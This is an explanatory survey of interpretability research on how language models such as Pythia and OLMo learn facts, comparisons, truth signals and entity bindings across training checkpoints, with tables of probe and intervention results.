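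Static vectors cannot provide causal evidence because they have no later computation to intervene on, so Barenholtz leaves such evidence outside his argument. He objects only to treating accurate decoding as proof of a world model, and does not claim that language models lack one. He suggests testing cases in which the text describes a location or date that differs from what the words alone would imply. For instance, if a text places a fictional town called New Lisbon in Norway, a probe on averaged name vectors would still tend to put it near Portugal, while a probe on a transformer that used the description should put it farther north.

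A researcher could test whether the model uses a map or country labels by asking it which of two Norwegian towns is further north and checking whether intervening on the latitude direction changes the answer.

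## Facts about places, people and quantities across checkpoints

Researchers have tracked individual facts through training much more closely than maps or timelines. A fact such as "the capital of Portugal is Lisbon" has a subject (Portugal), a relation (capital) and an object (Lisbon), and researchers can test at every checkpoint whether the model gives the right object. Country labels alone can produce much of a map's accuracy, so knowing when a model learns such facts helps to show when it could have a map.

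### A linear map from subject to object

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* asks when a model comes to handle a whole relation in one simple way. Suppose that a model reads five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by "The capital of Portugal is". Let s be the vector for "Portugal" at a middle layer, and let o be the vector at the last token in the final layer, from which the model predicts "Lisbon". Many layers lie between the two, so o is a complicated function F of s. The study tests whether one linear map does nearly the same job for every country:

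F(s) ≈ Ws + b

Unlike a probe, this map is not trained on labels. The researcher computes the Jacobian of F for each of eight example countries, which is a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of what remains of o after subtracting each country's Jacobian times s.

The main test of the map is an intervention. To make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Lisbon", the researcher uses an approximate inverse of W, written W⁺, to work out how s would have to change:

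new s = s + W⁺(o for Paris − o for Lisbon)

The map's causality score is the share of these edits that change the model's answer to the intended one. Like the interventions on birth years, it tests whether the model uses the map, not just whether the map can be decoded.

The study also measures faithfulness, which is how often the map and the model predict the same object. Faithfulness is a poor guide early in training because a checkpoint may predict the same common word for every country, and a map that always outputs that word would then be perfectly faithful. Causality avoids this problem, so the study relies on it to compare checkpoints.

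### Co-occurrence thresholds

The study fitted maps for 24 relations, including a country's largest city, a company's headquarters and a person's mother. It used eight checkpoints of two first-generation OLMo models, the 7B (April 2024 version) and the 1B (July 2024 version). The checkpoints ranged from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The study also used the finished GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight EleutherAI model trained on the Pile.

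For OLMo, the researchers reconstructed the training batches and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. This tells them how many times "Portugal" and "Lisbon" had appeared together by any given checkpoint. They didn't have the batches for GPT-J, so they counted the documents in the whole Pile that contain both names. Document counts are slightly too high, because training splits long documents into several sequences.

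Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at every OLMo checkpoint. A relation's map worked well once the relation passed the threshold, whether that happened by 41 billion tokens, as it did for some frequent relations, or a trillion tokens later.

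The larger models seem to need fewer examples, but the study acknowledges that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. It also makes no causal claim. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more predictable objects, and only experiments that insert facts into the training text can separate the effect of frequency from the effects of these other differences.

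The thresholds apply to relations rather than single facts. Each count is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so a few very common pairs can dominate it. If one pair in a relation co-occurred 100,000 times and 99 others ten times each, the average would be 1,010, just above OLMo-7B's threshold, even though the model had rarely seen most of the pairs.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the link is weaker for individual pairs. The researchers trained a regression to predict frequencies in the training data from the quality of the maps. It predicted the counts of objects in relations left out of its training to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For the co-occurrences of individual pairs, it did only marginally better than always guessing the average.

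The model can answer accurately about some relations that a linear map captures poorly. In OLMo-7B's training set, a star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average, and causality for this relation is 44%. The model still names the right constellation 84% of the time after five examples, so it must recall these facts in some way that one linear map does not capture. During training, causality can also rise before accuracy does. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was 65% when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly, and accuracy caught up later.

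### From a frequency to a date

Because the threshold does not depend on the stage of training, a relation's frequency gives a rough date for its map. If the training text is well shuffled, co-occurrences accumulate at a steady rate, and

tokens needed = threshold / (co-occurrences per token)

Take a hypothetical relation whose average pair co-occurs 5 times per billion tokens. In OLMo-7B it reaches 1,000 co-occurrences at 200 billion tokens. This model processes about 4.19 million tokens per step, so the date is about step 47,700. Of the checkpoints in the study, step 25,000 falls well short, with about 520 co-occurrences, and step 50,000 is the first above the threshold, with about 1,050. The same calculation for other rates gives these dates:

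| Co-occurrences per billion tokens | OLMo-7B reaches 1,000 at | OLMo-1B reaches 4,000 at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
| 25 | 40 billion | 160 billion |
| 5 | 200 billion | 800 billion |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |

These dates are closer to the latest a map is likely to appear than to predictions of when it first appears. A relation nearly always has a good map above the threshold, but some relations have one earlier. The study's checkpoints also can't test the first row for OLMo-7B, because the earliest is at 41 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that point at about step 20,000, which is 14% of the way through its training, so anything that happens in Pythia before then would fall before the first OLMo-7B measurement.

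At the other extreme, a relation as rare as stars and constellations would need roughly 95 trillion tokens to reach 1,000 co-occurrences.

The study did not test Pythia. GPT-J is the nearest substitute for Pythia-6.9B because it is similar in size and was trained on the same corpus. If GPT-J's threshold of 2,000 co-occurrences applied to Pythia-6.9B, a relation would need 6.7 co-occurrences per billion tokens to reach it within the 300 billion tokens of training. Many relations that can become linear during OLMo-7B's training would then stay below the threshold in Pythia-6.9B.

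The same method can't reliably estimate when a model forms a map of places, because no one has measured a threshold for coordinates, and how often the Pile names a country is only mildly related to how accurately Pythia's map places it.

### Locations and people in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed the April 2024 OLMo-7B more closely. It tested 40 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps from 21 to 838 billion tokens, and the finished model. The 160 facts it used cover ten relations. Three have a person's name as the answer: a book's author, a film's director and a company's chief executive. The other seven form the location group, although the answer for two is a language or a sport.

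Top-1 accuracy is the share of facts for which the first token of the correct answer is the model's most probable next token, and top-10 accuracy is the share for which it is among the ten most probable. Top-1 accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 (105 billion tokens) for locations and at step 70,000 (294 billion) for people.

Top-10 accuracy rose earlier than top-1 accuracy. For official languages, the right token was among the top ten for every country at step 5,000, the first checkpoint tested, but ranked first for all of them only from step 20,000. For people, top-10 accuracy was high from about step 65,000. Much of what the model still had to learn, therefore, was which of several plausible candidates was right. Counting a fact as known when it enters the top ten, instead of when it ranks first, dates the learning of official languages at least 15,000 steps earlier.

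Hakimi and colleagues suggest that facts about people take longer to learn because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes it harder to rank the right person first. A simpler explanation, based on their own counts, is that the names in the location group appear more often in the text they searched, about 92,000 times each compared with about 2,000 for those in the person group. These are counts of single names rather than pairs, so they cannot be compared with the co-occurrence thresholds, but they are consistent with the same pattern.

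The two groups also differ in how easy the answers are to guess. The sports relation has 12 athletes but only about four different sports, while each of the 17 companies has its own chief executive. A model that simply predicted popular sports would get some athletes right.

Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts for which the finished model gave the right token a probability above 75%, so accuracy has to end near 100%. The curves show when the model learned facts that it eventually knew well, but not how much it knew at any point. The person group has only 47 facts, so getting five more right or wrong changes its accuracy by more than 10 points.

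### Attention heads that change role

Hakimi and colleagues also traced which parts of OLMo-7B contribute to each answer. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and 32 feed-forward networks, one per layer, which process each token's vector separately. Starting from the predicted token, their method works backwards through the layers and keeps only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold.

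They then sorted the heads by where they were active. General heads contribute throughout a sentence, entity heads mainly at the subject and answer, and relation heads at the answers for one relation. Fact heads contribute only at the answer for one particular fact. The table gives the number of heads in three of these roles at the first checkpoint and in the finished model.

| Role | Step 5,000 | Finished model |
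|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including entity heads | 113 | 423 |

The model therefore starts with a few general-purpose heads and adds specialised ones later. The set of fact heads also changes during training. Of the heads that had this role at step 200,000 or in the finished model, only about a fifth had it at both points. This turnover is less striking given that step 200,000 is less than a third of the way through training, but accuracy was already high by then, so a model can keep giving the same answers while different heads produce them.

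The feed-forward networks changed much less. Most stayed general, and many took on a relation role around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this stability may come from the method. Each network contains thousands of neurons, so it is likely to contribute to almost everything.

The tracing method does not work on Pythia because it requires attention and the feed-forward network to act one after the other in each layer, as they do in OLMo. Pythia computes them in parallel, so it is unknown whether its heads specialise in the same order as OLMo's.

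### Which country is larger

Comparing two quantities takes more than recalling a fact. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models sentences to complete, such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Three of the nine tasks compare dates: the birth years of people, the release years of films and the founding years of universities. The other six compare the area of countries, the area and population of US states, the box office of films, and the endowment and student numbers of universities.

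A model asked whether France or Brazil is larger can answer in at least three ways. It can pick the name that appears more often in its pretraining data. In OLMo 2's data that is France, with 212 million mentions to Brazil's 67 million. It can also always pick the first name, or always the last. Or it can compare the areas and pick Brazil.

To find out which of these a checkpoint does, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choices from the log ratio of the two names' counts up to that checkpoint and the log ratio of the true values. Because every pair appears in both orders, the constant term captures any preference for the first or last name. They then removed each of these three terms in turn and measured how much the regression's accuracy fell. For example, if it predicts 80% of the choices with all three terms but only 72% without the counts, name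 frequency has an importance of 8 percentage points. The most important term defines the model's phase.

On country area, models of all four sizes began in a frequency phase and moved to a position phase. The 1B and 7B models stayed there. The true areas became the most important feature in the 13B model at about 1 trillion tokens, and in the 32B model at about 400 billion. Accuracy alone would have given a very different picture:

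| Tokens seen | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 billion (step 1,000) | 59.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| About 100 billion | 52.3% | 45.9% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| About 400 billion | 50.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| About 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| End of pretraining | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

The 7B model was as accurate at step 1,000 as at the end of pretraining, and the true areas play almost no role in the regression at either point. Its early success probably comes from name frequency, since larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62). If the first use of a fact were dated by 55% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, the 7B model's knowledge of country areas would be dated to step 1,000, even though, by Chan and colleagues' analysis, the model never learns to compare them.

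The position phase can mislead in a similar way. At 84 billion tokens, when the 32B model compared the birth years of pairs of people, it picked the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs and the right person in both orders for only 19.5%. Its overall accuracy was still about 56%, because a model that always picks the same position is right half the time. Running the comparisons a second time with the names reversed is enough to reveal this.

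Each task had two versions, one asking for the larger value and one for the smaller. At the 32B model's first checkpoint, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where picking the more familiar name is usually wrong, so the early choices are unlikely to reflect partial knowledge of the quantities. The later phases usually came in the same order as for country area, but some tasks skipped one. At the end of pretraining, the 32B model's answers about student numbers still depended on the order of the names for 37.5% of pairs.

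### The first 1,000 steps of OLMo-2-1B

The frequency phase was already fading in some models by the first regular OLMo-2 checkpoints, so Chan and colleagues retrained OLMo-2-1B from random weights for 1,000 steps and tested it every 200. Frequency was the most important feature in seven of the nine tasks at step 200 (0.42 billion tokens) and remained so at each later test. Its importance was greatest for the area of US states, where it fell from 21.3 points at step 200 to 8.3 at step 1,000. For film release years, it never exceeded about 2 points, which is weak evidence of a frequency phase.

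In the other two tasks, state population and film box office, the true values were the most important feature from the start. Chan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the 1B model is poor at both tasks even at the end of training. The features may also be hard to separate, because populous states and successful films probably get the most mentions. When two features carry nearly the same information, removing either one has little effect on the regression's fit.

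They also ran controlled experiments with models of 163 million weights, each trained on about a billion tokens for two passes, with three seeds. Models trained on natural text alone went through the frequency and position phases but never learned to compare areas. When correct comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, the true areas began to influence the models' answers at around step 2,500. At 1%, this happened within the first 1,000 steps, and there was no position phase. In one such model, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the added comparisons. The model learned to compare those pairs too, so it had not just memorised the answers.

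The frequency phase peaked at step 200 and was nearly the same whatever the share of comparisons. It became much weaker when the researchers selected natural text that mentions every country about equally often. This is evidence that uneven name frequencies cause the phase, at least in small models. But selecting text this way also changes its topics, which the researchers could not control for.

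Name frequency may confound map and timeline probes fitted to early checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that token frequency becomes easier to decode in Pythia-1B within the first 1,000 steps, and in the OLMo-2-1B rerun, the model's answers follow name frequency by step 200. At that stage, a probe for population or area could score well by detecting how common each name is. Frequency is less useful for predicting coordinates, but it can still help because English text names places in some regions far more than in others. A regression that predicts the same coordinates or dates from the logarithm of each name's count would show how much of the early score frequency explains. Pythia is well suited to this test because it has early checkpoints and a known data order.

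### Recalled facts and a truth signal in Pythia-6.9B

A model that has learned facts can also represent whether its input states them correctly. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to do this because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so detecting one helps predict the next sentence. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

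In the simplest experiments, small transformers trained on artificial facts learned in two phases. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500.

To see whether a real model does the same, they tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on strings of four factual statements, in which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and how well a linear probe on the model's vectors separated the true cases from the false ones. The probe's score is the AUC, the probability that it rates a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also measured how much more uncertain the model was about its next token after false statements than after true ones, as a difference in entropy.

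| Step | Tokens seen | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 168 billion | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
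| 143,000 | 300 billion | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

All three measures began to rise between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so there is no long period in which Pythia-6.9B recalls the facts but shows no truth signal. The curves separate later. By step 80,000, recall had reached 94% of its final value, the probe had made 90% of its eventual gain above 0.5, and the entropy difference had reached 81% of its final value.

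Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap in a real model because new facts appear throughout its training. The truth signal for well-known facts can then develop while the model is still memorising others. Plotting separate curves for common and rare facts would test this idea.

The probe's scores are also somewhat noisy. The AUC of 0.383 for the untrained model is well below chance, and the score fell from 0.835 at step 120,000 to 0.783 at step 130,000 before recovering. Differences of a few hundredths between checkpoints therefore mean little. The rapid rise in recall is much larger than this noise, but its timing is approximate because the researchers did not test step 2,000.

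### Knowledge that varies with the year of the web

Counting names misses facts that texts express in many different ways. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, avoided counting by using point-in-time models, a set of language models that differ only in the year from which their training text comes. They used eight such models of 4 billion weights, trained on web pages collected in each year from 2017 to 2024. For each benchmark question with its correct answer, they computed the average loss per token under every model, and from these a temporal variability score:

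TVS = standard deviation of the eight losses / mean of the eight losses

If the losses average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is 0.025. If the standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the score is 0.1, which suggests that the web covers the topic less evenly from year to year.

The score does not indicate when something happened. A page collected in 2020 may describe an event from 1789, and the questions come from general benchmarks of science, common sense and school subjects. One high-scoring sampled question asks when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite. The study therefore provides evidence about when models learn different kinds of knowledge, but not about when they form a timeline.

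Su and colleagues split 16,239 questions into three groups by score, matched for length, and tracked performance on each group across the checkpoints of six models, including two sizes each of Pythia and OLMo. At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, after 0.54 and 2 billion tokens respectively, the models did about equally well on the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. By the end, they did better on the high-scoring group in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

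Part of this gap reflects question difficulty, since adjusting for each question's average loss roughly halved it, to 3.7 points. Adjusting also for how well the point-in-time models answered each question reduced it to 1.4 points, with the high group ahead in only 22 of 36 combinations. The result is more robust on the benchmarks that depend most on knowledge, where the high group stayed ahead in all 18 combinations after the first adjustment. Each model has only one training run, and the high group's faster late improvement was not statistically significant across the four model families.

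Su and colleagues also measured how often answers appeared in a sample of the 7B OLMo model's training data. Between 83 billion and 2.5 trillion training tokens, the model's preference for the correct answer grew most on questions whose answers were rare in the data. This is consistent with the idea that models need more text to learn rare facts. But answer frequency explained only about 2% of the variation between questions, and temporal variability added about 0.1%, so neither could predict when the model would learn an individual fact.

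## Tracking entities within a text across checkpoints

A model can recall a country's capital from its weights, but it has to work out where a key is in a new story from the text. Suppose a story begins "The key is in the drawer. The coin is in the box." To complete "The key is in the" with "drawer", a model has to bind each object to its place. If the story continues "Anna moves the key from the drawer to the bag", the answer becomes "bag", and a model that can bind objects to places but not update those bindings will still answer "drawer". Researchers have followed binding through the checkpoints of both Pythia and OLMo 2, but the evidence on updating comes from finished models.

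### Decoding a binding in Pythia

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested binding with lists of nouns and tasks. Each prompt contains K pairs in the form "noun: task", followed by unrelated tokens and a question such as "The task for the key is:". Each trial uses new pairings of nouns and tasks, so stored knowledge doesn't help. A logistic-regression probe is trained to predict the correct task from the residual-stream vector at the last token of the question.

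There are 25 possible tasks, so random guessing would be right 4% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha use a stricter baseline of 1/K for K pairs, which is 16.7% for six pairs. A probe could reach this baseline by detecting which tasks appear in the prompt and picking one at random, without any information about which noun each task belongs to.

The table shows how probe accuracy at a fixed middle layer changed over pretraining. The rank correlation is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if it has no trend.

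| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation of accuracy with step | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | Near the baseline |
| 410M | 10 | 0.47 | Near the baseline |
| 1B | 14 | 0.89 | Well above it |
| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | Well above it |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | Well above it |

The trends for the two smallest models are not statistically significant. The three larger models finish between 65% and 71%. The 2.8B model is missing because of its duplicate weights.

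A control on fully trained models supports the view that the probe recovers a binding. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) kept a list of eight pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that recovered only the tasks present, or the most recent one, would score 12.5%. The probe scored 71.4% on Pythia-1.4B, 37.9% on Pythia-6.9B and 30.0% on Pythia-1B, but only 10.9% on Pythia-410M.

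These results don't show clearly when binding forms. In a second implementation of the experiment, probe accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose from 26% to 97%, while the accuracy of the model's own answers reached 61%. But the 26% came from the first checkpoint in the series and was already above the baseline, so the onset may be earlier than that checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether probe accuracy starts to rise before the accuracy of the model's answers. They estimated the lag as a factor of 1.15 in training steps, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.63. This interval includes 1, which would mean no lag, so they found no difference in onset.

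The main rise came after step 8,000. In another set of 400 trials per checkpoint, Ravulapalli and Chadha looked only at the questions that Pythia-1.4B got wrong. The probe recovered the right answer for 23% of these errors at steps 1,000 and 8,000, 51% at step 32,000 and 83% at step 143,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy rose only from 17.5% to 32%. The WordNet categories were decodable within the first 2,000 steps in Pythia-1B, but the comparison is loose because the binding probe used a different layer at each checkpoint, so some of its improvement could come from the choice of layer.

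The date probably also depends on how many pairs the test contains, so a checkpoint study with two pairs might well date binding earlier than one with six. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, trained transformers of 1.3 to 5 million weights directly on the task. In two implementations, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the median training time by four to six. These medians leave out the runs that never learned the task, and a model trained on web text may behave differently.

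For OLMo 2, Ravulapalli and Chadha report similar rises in the 1B model (14 checkpoints) and the 13B model (17 checkpoints), which end at 2.33 and 1.58 times the baseline. The 7B model shows no trend, but its six checkpoints stop at 34 billion tokens. The released material doesn't include the code that produced the OLMo 2 results, so nobody outside the project can check how Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layers or built the trials. They do not count these results as an independent replication.

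### Repairing wrong answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the model's errors by editing the vector at the question's last token. If the model answers "sweep" and the probe gives "paint", the edit pushes the vector from "sweep" towards "paint":

new vector = h + 0.5‖h‖u

Here h is the original vector, ‖h‖ is its length, and u is a unit vector pointing from the model's answer to the probe's. The remaining layers then run as usual. For comparison, a second edit moves h towards the known correct answer, and a third moves it in a random direction. The table shows how many errors each edit corrected.

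| Model | Step | Errors | Towards the probe's answer | Towards the known answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 35 | 98 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 100 | 159 | 15 |

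In Pythia-1.4B, edits guided by the probe correct almost no errors at step 1,000 and 64% of them at the end of training. The experiment doesn't show that the finished model holds the right answer but fails to output it.

An edit guided by the probe works only if the probe has the right answer and the later layers respond to the push. At step 8,000, pushing Pythia-1.4B towards the known answer already corrected 80% of errors, so the later layers were responding by then. The edits guided by the probe corrected only 19%. When the probe is right, the two edits are identical, so the whole difference must come from errors where the probe is wrong:

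rate for known answer − rate for probe's answer = q × (difference in rates where the probe is wrong)

where q is the share of errors on which the probe is wrong. The last factor cannot exceed 1, so q must be at least 80% − 19%, or about 61%. For most of the errors at step 8,000, then, the probe had not recovered an answer that the model could have failed to read out.

The later improvement in Pythia-1.4B may therefore come mostly from better probe answers, but the saved results don't include which individual edits had the right target. In Pythia-6.9B, edits towards the known answer also improved greatly after step 8,000, so the way later layers respond to edits probably changed too.

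The edit is also large, at half the length of the vector. It shows that the later layers respond to a large change in that direction, but the unedited model may not use the direction at all. Applying the edits to all 400 trials reduced Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% early in training, at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

A model's output scores can also retain the information when its answer is wrong. Suppose a model always gives "drawer" a score of 0, and gives "box" a score of −1 when the key is in the box and −2 when the key is in the drawer. The model always answers "drawer", but you could tell from the two scores where the key is. A probe on the vectors would be more accurate than the model's answers, even though the readout had preserved the key's location.

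Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the readout loses information in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final vector and another on the scores for the 25 tasks. If it does, the first decoder should do better. On examples the finished model got wrong, the first decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, and the difference in their losses was indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the readout loses no information, because both decoders had only 20 training examples per task and did poorly on the new prompt wording. The comparison also used only one model seed and one test wording.

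### Order of mention in OLMo-2-7B

A model could answer a question about the coin by looking for the fact about the coin, or by first working out that this is the second fact in the story and then looking up the second fact. Earlier, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model binds an object to its attribute by attaching matching vectors, called binding IDs, to both.

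Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, argues that models represent a question by the position of the fact it asks about. As evidence, Zhou measures how the vector at the last token of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second. The ordinal vector is the average of this change over many lists.

To test whether the vector represents the name or the position, Zhou reverses the order of the facts and asks the same two questions. If it represents the name, switching from the key to the coin should change the vector in the same direction as before, giving a cosine near 1. If it represents the position, the cosine should be near −1, because the switch now goes from the second fact to the first. In finished Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the cosine was between −0.82 and −0.93.

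The position is that of the fact rather than the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For facts with two subjects like this, the vector was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

Zhou also adds the ordinal vector to a question about the first fact in a new list, with new names and contents. If the model uses the same representations of position to look up facts in every list, it should answer with the second fact's content. Across all pairs of positions in four-fact lists, these edits produced the intended answer in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B.

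Zhou then repeated these tests on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. In the table, "explained by position" is the share of the variation between questions that the average vector for each position accounts for, at the layer where this share is largest. The last three columns show how often an edit at layer 16 produced the intended answer. The "own vector" edit inserts the vector the model produces for the other question, so it serves as a ceiling.

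| Step | Tokens seen | Correct answers, no edit | Cosine, order reversed | Explained by position | Ordinal vector | Random direction | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4,000 | 17 billion | 24.9% | 0.25 | 29% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 50.0% | −0.61 | 52% | 25.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 63.9% | −0.74 | 61% | 23.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
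| 50,000 | 210 billion | 67.4% | −0.74 | 74% | 50.1% | 9.3% | 56.8% |
| 99,000 | 416 billion | 79.9% | −0.71 | 71% | 46.0% | 6.3% | 55.9% |
| 200,000 | 839 billion | 86.1% | −0.56 | 62% | 21.7% | 4.6% | 29.7% |
| 400,000 | 1.7 trillion | 91.5% | −0.65 | 69% | 23.5% | 2.0% | 35.9% |
| 929,000 | 3.9 trillion | 89.2% | −0.59 | 66% | 14.6% | 2.5% | 24.3% |
| Final model | After mid-training | 92.4% | −0.78 | 71% | 33.1% | 1.8% | 61.8% |

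At step 1,000, the vector depends on the name and does not depend on position. By step 10,000, it depends mostly on position, although the model answers only half the questions correctly.

Zhou concludes that questions are organised by position before the model can use the position to find an answer. The evidence for this order comes from the checkpoint at step 4,000, where position explains 29% of the variation but the model's answers are no better than guesses among the four contents, and adding the ordinal vector has no more effect than adding a random one. However, inserting the model's own vector for the other question also has almost no effect, so layer 16, where these edits are made, may not influence the answer yet. In that case, the edits cannot show whether the model uses position in another layer. Tests at more layers and at more of the public checkpoints before step 10,000 could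 settle the order.

The arrangement of this process across layers takes much longer to settle. Zhou sorts layers into three groups. In the first, the ordinal vector can redirect the answer. In the second, only a whole vector copied from another list can do so. In the third, a copied vector brings the other list's answer with it, so the vector carries content instead of a position. Layers in the first group appear at step 10,000, are absent at step 25,000, return from step 50,000 to 400,000, and are absent again at step 929,000. Layers in the third group appear from step 99,000. All three groups first occur together at step 200,000, but they form one continuous sequence only in the final model.

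This explains why the effect of the ordinal vector at layer 16 peaks at step 50,000 and then falls while the model's answers keep improving. A researcher who tracked only layer 16 might conclude that the model was losing the mechanism. The orderly final arrangement can't be credited to the mid-training data alone, because the final OLMo-2-7B is an average of three runs whose learning rates fell to zero.

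Zhou's result also affects how to interpret the binding probe. If a vector encodes only "second fact", a linear probe trained to name the task will fail, because the task in the second fact changes from trial to trial. A model could therefore identify the right fact while the task probe's accuracy is still 1/K. A probe for the fact's position would show when in training this earlier step develops.

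### Stories in which objects move

Stories in which an object moves, for example from a drawer to a bag, test whether a model can update the object's location as well as bind the object to a location. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses templates for short stories in which a person tidies a room. The simplest have one object and one place, and the hardest have four of each. Each test has two possible continuations, such as "Later, Anna picked up the key from the bag" and the same sentence with "drawer", each followed by a new destination. The model passes if it gives the correct continuation the higher total probability, so chance is 50%.

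Each model was tested on 550 stories. Accuracy rose with every increase in Pythia's size, from 53.5% at 70M to 89.6% at 12B. OLMo-2 scored 88.5% at only 1B. People who chose between two answers on the four easier levels were right 79.3% of the time. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that Pythia-410M tracks entities at human level. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely objects, such as a cathedral, changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

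The results are weaker evidence of updating than of binding. Judging by the published examples, the object stays where the story first puts it in three of the 11 kinds of story. In several others, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentions, so a model could reject it just by preferring places that appear in the text. A harder test would always use the object's old place in the wrong continuation, as in one of the published examples about a wallet.

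Even then, a model could answer correctly by finding the last sentence that names the object and taking the last place in that sentence. This rule gives "bag" for the key and the correct current state in all the published examples, but it would fail if Anna put the key in the bag and then emptied the bag into the box. The experiment therefore shows that even small models prefer recent information about an object, but not whether they can follow a chain of consequences.

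### The claim that code training is needed

Earlier studies using the boxes task found that small models performed much worse. In this task, a model reads the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects, and then lists what each box contains. Kim and Schuster (2023) found that GPT-3.5 could do this to some extent but GPT-3 could not, and suggested that training on code made the difference.

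*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tested this idea by comparing models with copies of them that were trained further on code. Code Llama outperformed Llama 2 at 13B and 70B, and DeepSeek-Coder outperformed DeepSeek at 7B. The smaller Llama and Gemma pairs showed only minor gains. Neither model in those pairs beat random guessing among the objects mentioned with the box for boxes whose contents had changed more than once or twice.

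The study also shows that a model can be much better at binding than at updating. The original Llama 7B was correct for 97.9% of the boxes that no operation had affected, but for only 4.3% of those that at least one had. It could copy a description but hardly ever revise it, which cannot be seen from its overall accuracy of 28.7%.

In the Llama and DeepSeek pairs, the code models were trained on 500 billion to 2 trillion more tokens than their counterparts, so an equal amount of ordinary text might also have helped. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that adding just any structured data isn't enough, but most of the mathematics datasets were much smaller than the code datasets.

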